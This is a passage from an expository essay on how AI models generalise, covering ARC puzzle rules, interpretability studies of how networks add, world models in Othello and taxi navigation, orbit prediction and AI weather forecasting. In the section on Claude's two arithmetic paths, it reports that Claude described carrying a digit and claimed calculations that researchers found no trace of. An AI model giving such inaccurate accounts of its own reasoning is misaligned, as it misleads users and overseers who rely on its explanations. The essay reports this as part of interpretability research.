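When an intended and an unintended rule produce the same grid, as with `2 4 7`, the grid can't show which rule the model used. Wrong grids are more informative. In one puzzle, the solver should remove the top and bottom shapes. Gemini's stated rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two, and its grid was wrong. If a model draws the particular wrong grid that its unintended rule predicts, it probably used that rule or something equivalent. More than half of o3's wrong grids with text came with an unintended rule that fitted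 the examples, so this check could be tried on many of them.

The check was looser with images. On about a fifth of the tasks, o3 stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid, yet the researchers counted its rules and grids as matching 97.4% of the time. They apparently allowed for misread sizes and colours.

A model may also state a different type of rule each time it attempts a task. The researchers ran 48 of the tasks three times with text and no tools. The share of each type of rule stayed about the same, but a model's three rules for a task all fell into the same category in only 54% to 56% of cases. The results therefore support claims about how often a model uses unintended rules, but not about which rule it uses for a particular puzzle.

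In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) found a related problem in newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They asked each model to write the rule of an ARC puzzle as a program. In separate conversations, the model had to use the rule in other ways, such as judging whether new pairs of grids followed it or making up a new pair. The five models were 25 to 52 percentage points less likely to pass all five of these tests than to draw the right grid for the original puzzle.

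When a model wrote a correct program but gave a wrong answer to another test, the program and the answer agreed only 21.1% of the time. This figure is less damaging than it looks, because a wrong answer must contradict a program that is right in every case. The errors still show that a model can state a rule correctly in one conversation and fail to apply it in another. *PotARCin* has no comparable scores for people, who might also get one test out of five wrong.

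The rules in the ConceptARC study are better evidence about how the model reached its answer, because each came in the same reply as the grid. But they still fall far short of describing the mechanism. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell, who worked on both studies, calls stated rules "only a first approximation" to an account of why a model gave its answer.

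### A defect or only a difference

Calling a rule unintended could be a polite form of chauvinism. Beger and colleagues say they regard such rules as different from those humanlike reasoning would produce, not as incorrect. ARC's creator, François Chollet, presented it as a measure of a humanlike form of intelligence, and unintended rules are direct evidence against the claim that a model reasons as humans do. They weaken the claim that its ability is general only if they fail more often on new grids than the intended rules do.

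The study's figures allow a rough test. With text and tools, o3 drew the right grid 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, 55% when its rule was unintended but correct, and 35% when its rule was incorrect. For Gemini the figures were 95%, 54% and 16%, and for Claude 77%, 36% and 24%. The unintended but correct rules all fitted the examples, but they often failed on the next grid.

This comparison favours the intended rules, because the designers' rule decides which grid counts as right. As with the letter strings, a model can be marked wrong for choosing another sensible rule that fits the examples. The models may also have used unintended rules mainly on harder puzzles. Still, a rule that depends on yellow having a higher number than red is hard to defend, because the numbering is arbitrary.

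Some unintended rules are partly sound. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to turn a magenta cell black if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid, and otherwise to leave it magenta. Reaching the edge is a good test of whether an area lies outside a closed shape, but the rule applies it cell by cell. In a solid magenta square three cells wide, the middle cell touches no black, so it would stay magenta even if the square was outside. A tester can check for this fault without considering whether people think in terms of cells.

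Beger and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of whether models depend on the number codes. They gave GPT-5.2 the public evaluation puzzles from ARC and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, twice with the usual digits and twice with a symbol replacing each digit, such as `!` for 0 and `@` for 3. This kept the intended rules the same but removed any pattern in the size of the numbers. Scores fell from 77.2% and 80.8% to 63.2% and 67.1% on ARC, and from 22.5% and 23.5% to 16.8% and 13.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

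The researchers suggest that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model too closely to the usual code, and that it may have been using numerical shortcuts. The results fit that explanation, but the test didn't collect any rules, so it can't show that the lost marks came from unintended rules. Arrays of symbols may simply be harder for a model to read. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *ARC Prize 2025* that the reasoning of current models is tied to what they already know, which can raise their scores on familiar kinds of test. A cleaner experiment would keep the digits and present each puzzle several times with the colours numbered differently. A model that relied on shapes should produce the same picture every time.

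GPT-5.2 also kept more than four fifths of its score on ARC, so most of its success there didn't depend on the digits.

A model can also succeed on new problems while representing them in an unfamiliar way. ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in the series, puts models into games without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by playing. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes. It wrote these in a dense algebraic shorthand that recorded where objects were and which moves should come next. With software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, it scored up to 99.9%. In one set of runs with that software, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Few people would take notes like Astra's, but that is no reason to doubt that it had learned the games.

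### Ten test grids for each puzzle

A small number of tests may not expose an unintended rule. In one ConceptARC puzzle about stacked shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by finding the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This rule has nothing to do with stacking, yet it gives the right answer on all three test grids.

For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote software that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. They used it to make 1,600 puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids, and checked them by hand. They then tested eight open-weight language models, which anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%.

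If the model's successes had been scattered at random, it would have got all ten grids right in only about 1% of puzzles, so it clearly handled some rules much more reliably than others. But the low rate of complete success doesn't show that it used unintended rules on the other puzzles. The model saw each test grid separately and had to work out the rule each time, so it may have found the right rule for some of a puzzle's grids and not for others. It may also have found the right rule but made mistakes in applying it. A solver who always knew the rule and drew 86% of grids correctly would get all ten right in only about 22% of puzzles. The study scored grids but not stated rules, and it gives no human scores for the new puzzles.

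Another result suggests that three examples often fit too many possible rules. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the examples alone. It got all ten test grids right in 2% of puzzles with three examples per puzzle, and in 58.3% with 24. The second figure is far higher than that of any of the language models, which had only three examples.

The researchers also recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity just after it had read the examples, to see how it represents the puzzles. They measured how often the activity for one puzzle was more similar to that for another puzzle with the same label than to that for a puzzle with a different label. Chance would give 50%. At the stage of processing where the effect was strongest, the figure was 73.4% when the label was the operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving an object, and 64.5% when it was the intended concept.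 Comparing only puzzles whose grids looked alike reduced the first figure to 71.6%, so visual similarity explains little of the result.

The model therefore groups the puzzles differently from the benchmark's designers. Moving an object is also an abstract idea that applies to many different scenes, so this grouping is hardly a failure of abstraction. The study does not measure how people would group the same puzzles, and they might also put the ones about moving things together. Mondorf and colleagues point out that their evidence is only correlational. Unlike Anthropic's researchers in the Texas example, they did not alter the model's activity, so the model may not use this grouping to solve the puzzles.

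## What interpretability has found about how models add

Addition suits experiments that alter a model's activity because every sum has one right answer, most people learned a standard method at school, and researchers have worked out several methods that networks use instead. They can test how many sums each method works for and where it fails without first deciding whether it looks like proper adding.

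### Addition by rotation

Addition modulo 10 keeps only the last digit of the total, so 7 + 8 gives 5. One way to compute this is to place the digits 0 to 9 around a circle, 36° apart, and add their angles. 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°, which sum to 540°. Subtracting a full turn of 360° leaves 180°, the position of 5. The method works for all 100 pairs of digits without columns or carrying.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in a small network they had trained to add modulo 113. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 in training, and eventually got nearly all the others right.

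The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It combines two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

For 7 + 8 on the ten-digit circle, the cosine and sine of the summed angle are −1 and 0, the coordinates of the point at 180°. The network then gives every possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* is the angle between successive numbers. The right answer gets the highest score, 1.

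With 113 numbers on one circle, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 out of 1, so a little noise could put it ahead of the right one. The network avoids this by using five circles, on which successive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the first circle, but only about 1.4 out of 5 on all five together if they count equally.

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network relied on these circles by removing parts of its activity. Removing any one of the five circles from the output made the predictions clearly worse, while removing everything except the five made them slightly better. With all five removed from its last layer of processing, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

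*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) takes the circular representation as established and tries to explain why training so reliably produces it from random starting points.

### Memorised answers in the way

In its first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the pairs it had seen and did badly on the rest. The rotation circuit formed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, yet results on new pairs hardly changed. As the network lost its memorised answers between passes 9,400 and 14,000, those results suddenly improved, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

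Nanda and colleagues could see the circuit forming because they also tested a version of the network's output that kept only the five circles. That version's errors began to fall before the ordinary test showed any improvement. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on their work, describes the general algorithm at this stage as heavily hampered by "noise" from the memorised one. Weight decay, a constant pressure during training to keep the network's internal numbers small, eventually removed the noise. The rotation circuit needs smaller numbers than the memorised answers do. Without weight decay or something similar, the network's results on the ordinary test never suddenly improved.

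A tester who saw only the answers at pass 9,000 would have concluded that the network had memorised its examples and learned nothing general. That conclusion would have been a case of auxiliary oversight, because the memorised answers meet both of Millière and Rathkopf's conditions for an auxiliary factor: they made performance worse, and remembering particular sums is not part of being able to add.

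It is less clear that the network was competent at that stage. Researchers had to delete part of its output to show its ability under "ideal conditions", which is much more help than giving a nervous student a quiet room. The experiment supports the claim that the network contained a mostly finished general procedure, but without the deletion, the network would still have given wrong answers on new pairs.

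### A different route around the circle

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different method from rotation. They called the rotation method the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

The Pizza method takes the point halfway between two numbers. On the ten-digit circle, the midpoint of 7 and 8 lies at 270°. The digits 2 and 3 also add up to 5, and their midpoint lies at 90°, on the same line through the centre. Every pair that gives 5 has its midpoint on this line, and each other answer has its own line. The network therefore only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it is in.

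Unlike the Clock, this method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The digits 1 and 6 are opposite, so their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. The midpoint of 2 and 7 is also the centre, so the method can't tell which pair adds up to 7 and which to 9. No two of 59 evenly spaced numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close, and a single circle is unreliable for them. The network makes up for this with further circles on which the numbers are in a different order. One circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy, and the three main ones together gave 99.7%.

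Which method a network learned depended on design details that nobody would mention when describing its abilities. The Clock requires multiplying two inputs, while the Pizza requires only absolute values, which some networks can compute more easily. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in clean circles. So in actual networks, several procedures can each cover a whole task, and the argument against the chauvinist depends on this.

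Some researchers doubt that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues compared hundreds of trained circuits. They grouped all the neurons that contribute to the same representation, instead of studying neurons one at a time, and concluded that both kinds of network implement the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also looks for a common procedure behind circuits that earlier work had found dissimilar.

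This dispute is a problem for anyone who wants to count "any substantive difference" against a model, because researchers can inspect every number inside these tiny networks and still disagree about whether two of them differ in substance. Both methods get the sums right, however, so judging generality doesn't require settling the dispute.

### Numbers on a helix

Nobody trained GPT-J, a language model released in 2021, specifically to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark nevertheless found circles in its internal activity, together with a straight line. They describe its internal state for a number *a* as

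*h*(*a*) = *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

The brackets hold nine quantities, and *C* is a table of fitted numbers that converts them into the model's much longer internal state. The first quantity grows steadily with *a*. The other eight give positions on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A point that moves along a line while going round a circle traces a helix, like a spiral staircase.

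For ordinary addition, the model turns all four dials. This is how 36 + 59 comes out:

| Circle repeats every | 36 | 59 | Total | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360° = 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540° = 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The circle of 100 would be enough if the model could read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the circle of ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the model uses several circles to compensate for its imprecision. As a rough test, they tried adding along a straight line fitted to the model's number representations. The line fitted very closely, but adding along it got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80%.

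The method is less strange than the word "trigonometry" makes it sound. As they also point out, decimal digits work in a similar way, since the last digit repeats every 10 numbers and the last two every 100.

### Whether the model uses the helix

A formula with nine quantities might fit the activity without describing anything the model uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by changing the model's internal state while it added. In such an experiment, researchers might give the model 20 + 59, replace its internal state for 20 with the one the formula gives for 36, and measure how much the model's score for 95 rises.

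At the most effective stage of processing, inserting the model's own state for the right number raised the score by 8.34 on average, and inserting a state computed from the helix formula raised it by 7.21. The increase was 6.13 for a standard statistical summary with the same number of components and 3.09 for a polynomial formula. Deleting the helix from the model's activity did about as much damage as deleting the whole state. A control helix, fitted to the numbers in scrambled order, had no such effect.

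This is strong evidence that GPT-J adds with the helix, but the researchers found only which layers of the model combine the two numbers, not exactly how they do it. The statistical summary did better than the helix for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving *x* − *a* = 0, so the model's representation of numbers must contain something more. The helix was also a weaker account of how Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate adder of the three models tested, represents the answer. The researchers think it probably uses additional methods.

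GPT-J's mistakes show that wrong answers can mislead us about how a model adds. When it gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 in 36 + 59 writes 85, which is also 10 too low. If GPT-J were failing to carry, it should have been 10 too low more often when the last digits added up to 10 or more, and it wasn't. The error seems to arise in the final step, where the model turns the helix into an answer. The scores of possible answers rise and fall every 10 numbers, so 85 and 105 score highly along with 95, and smaller numbers generally score higher, which favours 85 over 105.

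### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied individual neurons in GPT-J and three other models. They found that a small share of the neurons, about 200 in each of the later layers, did most of the arithmetic. Each responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron in Llama3-8B was active because the result was between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others might respond when the first number is even.

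The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to such a rule. When they silenced all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the calculations it applied to fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, a larger drop than on other calculations. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

This conclusion is partly compatible with the helix. A neuron that responds to even numbers reads the circle of two, and one that responds to a range could be reading the straight line. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use circular features but regard them as only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark's account is also incomplete, because describing GPT-J's most important neurons with the helix reproduced roughly 75% of their performance.

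Crude rules can combine into an exact method, although "bag of heuristics" sounds like a judgment on the models' ability and Nikankin and colleagues contrast it with a "genuine" algorithm, such as children's column addition. Suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180 and another boosts results ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 get both boosts, and a third neuron with a narrower range can single out 158. The combination could therefore cover every sum even though no single rule does.

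The better evidence against generality is that the models make mistakes. To find out why, the researchers compared 50 calculations that Llama3-8B got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, more of the relevant neurons applied to the calculations it got wrong, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. This suggests that errors come from weak or unreliable rules rather than from whole classes of sums that no rule covers. The comparison is fairly small, though, and the researchers admit that they could only look for kinds of rule that people would recognise.

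### Claude's two paths

The two paths that Anthropic found in Claude, one for the rough size of a sum and one for its last digit, also give partial answers that combine. For 36 + 59, the last-digit path uses the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Claude has therefore memorised an addition table, but only for single digits, like the one many people know by heart. This table needs at most 100 entries, compared with 10,000 for all pairs of numbers up to 99.

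The component for 6 and 9 is also active when Claude completes a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 was published in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998. The text contains no explicit sum, so this is better evidence that the component is general than more questions in the usual format would be.

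The researchers also traced the computation in the conversation where Claude said it had carried the 1, and found the same paths as before, with no sign of carrying. Claude's explanation was partly right about the process, since it began with adding 6 and 9, and Claude does use a stored fact about those digits.

Some of Claude's explanations are accurate. When it worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, Anthropic found internal activity for the step Claude described, taking the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. A reader could not have told from the two explanations alone which to believe.

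### How far each method reaches

The mechanisms differ more in the range of sums they cover than in how strange they look.

| Mechanism | Range studied | Known weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | All pairs modulo 113 | Cannot take in numbers above 112 |
| Pizza | All pairs modulo 59 | Numbers almost opposite on a circle, unless other circles compensate |
| Helix in GPT-J | Sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 | Answers off by 10, especially with larger numbers |
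| Heuristics in Llama3-8B | Numbers and results up to 1,000 | Calculations where the rules give weak support to the right answer |
| Claude's two paths | Sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 | Estimates that are off by five or more |
| Table of all pairs | Whatever its makers entered | Everything else |

A stored table doesn't explain the small network's success well. A table of its training pairs would have covered only about 30% of the pairs left out of training, even if it treated 7 + 8 and 8 + 7 as the same. Llama3-8B also has too few important neurons for each to store one sum. It has about 3,200 for addition, while there are about 500,000 sums with a total of up to 1,000.

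A table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would be more accurate than GPT-J, which gets 80.5% of them right, and would be the better choice for someone who needs only those sums. The helix has the advantage of following a rule. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a circle without using any number that ends in 3, the missing numbers lay roughly where the circle predicted. But the rule has limits. GPT-J's representation changes abruptly at 100, so the researchers confined their claims to smaller numbers. The four circles also can't distinguish 35 from 135, because all of them repeat after 100, so the model needs the straight line or something else to tell them apart.

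Longer numbers need another mechanism. Rotation gives the last digit of 7 + 8 but loses the 1 that should carry into the next column. Models such as Gemma 2 9B process a number one digit at a time, and Kantamneni and Tegmark note that these models must also have some way of combining the digits. In the ten-digit sums that Wen, Zhu and colleagues studied in 2026, errors arose in the noisy carry. A general method for two-digit sums is therefore little evidence that a model can add long numbers. The same would be true of a child who had learned single-digit sums but not carrying.

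### Patterns that do no work

These networks also contain information they hardly use. The small network that adds modulo 113 had six circles in its first layer but made significant use of only five. The Pizza network had three extra circles, which gave only 16.7% accuracy on their own. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these formed early in training to help with opposite numbers and were later no longer needed. Someone who only looked for circles would have counted every circle as part of the method.

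In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) hold that a model represents something only if an internal pattern helps cause the relevant behaviour in a way that explains why the model succeeds. Their main example is a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the Golden Gate Bridge is mentioned in any of several languages or shown in a picture. When researchers set the pattern's activation to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

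That experiment shows that the pattern can control what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence about what the pattern does at normal strength. The helix experiments are more convincing on this point because they inserted the kind of states the model produces on its own. Interventions can still mislead, and Anthropic warns that some of the mechanisms it reports may be artefacts of its tools.

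### When one model uses several methods

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding in language models: having concepts, keeping track of facts, and grasping the principles that connect the facts. A model reaches the highest level when it stops relying on memorised facts and develops a compact circuit that covers them. They argue that the lower-level mechanisms remain when a model reaches a higher level. The same model may recite a memorised passage, follow a shallow statistical pattern and apply a general rule, so it is a mistake to picture it as only a lookup table like Block's. They would ask which mechanism handles a particular task rather than how much language models understand in general.

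One may object to their use of the word "understanding". By their definition, the network that adds modulo 113 grasps a principle, although it has no notion that 50 is more than 49. Block would probably have called this definition liberal. But their point about mixtures doesn't depend on the word, and it makes a plain yes or no less informative as an answer to "can this model add?" If a model remembers that 25 + 25 is 50 but works out 36 + 59, its accuracy on a test depends on how many familiar sums the tester included. A yes or no also leaves out that the model recalled some of its right answers and worked out others. It is more useful to say which sums the model gets right and, if known, which mechanism produces the answers.

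People also mix memory and calculation. Most adults remember 25 + 25 and work out 36 + 59, and nobody doubts that they can add. Mixing methods is therefore no reason in itself to deny that a model can add. But adults can usually work out a sum when they don't remember the answer, and a tester can't assume that a model can. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the general procedure was largely in place for thousands of training passes while memorised answers kept it from working.

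## Models that predict well without capturing what generates the data

Researchers often train a model on records from a small world whose rules they know completely, such as a board game or a street plan, to find out whether it learns a narrow method or a general one. If the model's internal activity represents those rules and the current situation, they call the representation a world model.

### Othello without a board

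Othello-GPT is a small language model from 2022 that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs it traps in a line. The model receives only the list of squares played so far, so it has to infer which discs have changed colour.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) gave evidence that the model keeps a record of the board and uses it to predict moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then found that this record has a simple form, in which each square is marked "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view, rather than "black" or "white". The researchers could control the model's moves by editing the record with simple arithmetic. Someone who looked only for a record of black and white pieces, as most people would, could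 easily have underrated the model.

Researchers then debated how the model computes the board. A 2024 post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argues that the model uses many independent rules, each dealing with a small part of the board. One rule might be that if a player has just taken a corner and the next two squares are occupied, the disc beside the corner now belongs to that player. The post doesn't rule out that the model also uses a single compact algorithm, and a reader commented that a collection of local rules may be close to the best that a network of this design can do. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) argues that models trained on Othello learn the game's structure rather than merely memorising patterns.

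These claims are compatible because many local rules could together produce the right board, as with the heuristics for arithmetic. A tester has to put the model in positions unlike those it trained on to find out how widely the rules work.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next direction in taxi rides through Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under varying simulated traffic, and a third on random wandering.

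The models were excellent by ordinary measures. Nearly 100% of the next turns they predicted were legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

Vafa and colleagues argue that a model's legal next moves are weak evidence that it has a world model. They imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states because the columns are rarely full.

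They therefore designed two tests that look further ahead. In both, a model "accepts" a sequence of turns if it gives every turn a probability above 1%. The first test takes two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The legal continuations are identical, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same ones after either route. The second test takes two different situations and finds short sequences of turns that are legal from only one of them. It measures how many of these sequences the model accepts where they are legal and rejects where they are not.

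The researchers also forced detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last five columns show the share of routes that stayed legal at each detour rate.

| Training routes | Same place, treated alike | Different places, told apart | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
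|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10 | 20 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 5 | 24 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 50 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The two models that did badly on the new tests performed far worse when one turn in ten was a detour, which would have been hard to predict from the older measures. Two versions of Othello-GPT also got very different results. The version trained on championship games treated equivalent positions alike 0% of the time, and only 5% of its games stayed legal when the researchers replaced one move in ten. For the version trained on synthetic games, the figures were 98% and 97%. The model in the heuristics post predicts legal moves, which suggests that it is the synthetic version, and if so, a model that uses a collection of local rules can be quite robust.

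Vafa and colleagues then drew the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the model trained on random wandering, the best of the three models. They used real streets wherever they could and added a false one only when a route required it. Some streets on the map were labelled north-west but ran east, and others would have needed flyovers. A map drawn from correct routes with errors inserted at the same rate was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's map of Manhattan was incoherent.

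### A good map and a lost driver

That conclusion about the random-route model now looks wrong. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the model's internal activity and found a faithful map. They could identify the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections they tested. The model also uses this map to choose turns. When the researchers edited the activity to move the taxi to another intersection beside its destination, the model chose the correct turn from the new position in 93% of 200 sampled cases, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

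The model makes mistakes when it loses track of its current position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, and when the signal for the current one is weak, the signal for another can override it. This happens mostly on long trips, when the destination is still far away. States at least 60 moves into a trip and at least 20 from its end made up 0.1% of states in ordinary training conditions but 5.4% of states in the mapping test. The control inserted errors at random, which may be why it didn't reproduce this kind of failure.

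When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal throughout each trip, the share of trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3% in the mapping test, and success under heavy detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The test of equivalent routes had also been strict. A pair fails if the model rejects even one turn in 30 sampled continuations. If those averaged 50 turns, a model that erred independently once in 2,000 turns would fail about half the pairs. In all 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including the 94 that failed, the model had correctly placed both routes at the same intersection.

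The original diagnosis is better supported for the models trained on shortest routes. The one without simulated traffic found the shortest route 97% of the time, but the researchers could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in it.

The detours exposed a real limit in the random-route model's ability to keep track of its position, but not in its map. Having a map and tracking position are separate abilities, and navigating requires both. The limit therefore counts against a claim that the model can navigate, but not against a claim that it has a map.

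### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts planetary orbits has learned the physics behind them. They simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a network of 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions for new systems had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

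They then gave the network some further training, or fine-tuning, on a different task: predicting the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to

*m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*²,

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems. It returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. As a check, they fitted a simple method that had direct access to the true masses, positions and velocities. The formula search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

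The comparison favored the simple method. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so nobody could work out the size of the force from the path alone. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning. The network also predicted poorly in a separate test on our own solar system, which is better evidence because the researchers rescaled the forces for each planet so that its mass no longer mattered.

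Vafa and colleagues found similar evidence in a broader test, fine-tuning the network on 100 small, invented tasks that each depended on the planets' physical state. A model that had organised its knowledge around Newtonian mechanics should extend what it learned to physically similar situations. The network often made different predictions for very similar states and similar predictions for very different ones.

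The paper's Othello results were more mixed. When the researchers fine-tuned Othello-trained models to draw the board, the boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right set of moves. The models seemed to have learned enough of the board to play legally. Even so, training on the game helped with other questions about it, such as whether black or white had more discs. A network with that training answered correctly 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for the same type of network without it.

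Later work traced part of the orbit failure to the way the network received its data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network had to treat each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places. They used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. A network given 100 earlier positions then represented the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, much as Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton. A network limited to the last two positions instead represented the force almost perfectly.

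The Kepler-like network made better long-range predictions because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the Newton-like network would predict well in situations far outside its training, but they didn't test this. They also read these quantities out of the networks but didn't alter them to see whether the predictions depended on them.

### Hurricanes that a model had never seen

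Nobody forecasts the world's weather in their head, so there is no human strategy to compare AI weather models with. They are usually compared with physics-based simulations of the atmosphere. The AI models learn from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, without solving the physical equations that the simulations use.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether one of these models, FourCastNet, could learn about the strongest storms from weaker ones. Its normal training data covered 1979 to 2015. Stronger storms have lower air pressure, so for one version the researchers removed every sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. To control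 for the smaller dataset, they trained another version with the same amount of data removed but the strong storms left in. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, using 970 hPa as the threshold for Category 5.

The full and control versions forecast the strengthening of these storms fairly well, but the version trained without strong storms did not. If a forecast began while the cyclone was still weak, the predicted pressure fell quickly only until about 988 hPa and barely went below 980. If it began when the cyclone was already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, the model predicted that the cyclone would weaken. Yet this version was about as good as the others on everyday weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms, so an average score would have hidden its failure to warn of the most dangerous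 winds.

The model had seen pressures this low outside the tropics, but storms there develop differently and pressure is less closely tied to wind speed, so those examples didn't help. A version trained without strong storms in the western Pacific still learned from those in another tropical ocean. It forecast that Pacific storms would intensify, and it roughly matched the full version on 3 of 13. In a shorter account of the work, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues add that other AI models have forecast extreme rainfall that was new to one region but common elsewhere.

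The researchers also checked whether the forecasts obeyed gradient-wind balance, a relation between wind and pressure that holds in real cyclones. Neither version's forecasts obeyed it within about 200 km of the storm's centre, and the full version did no better than the one that failed. Violating the balance therefore doesn't explain why only the full version could forecast Category 5 storms.

### What later weather tests found

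*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but worse in the rare cases when a storm turned suddenly, as Typhoon Khanun did in 2023.

Newer models produce many possible forecasts instead of one, and their record is better. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three of them with the leading European physics-based system on 178 cyclones. The best, FGN, predicted location better than the European system for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. It still tended to underestimate peak winds, but the link between stronger winds and lower pressure was almost as close in its storms as in the reference data.

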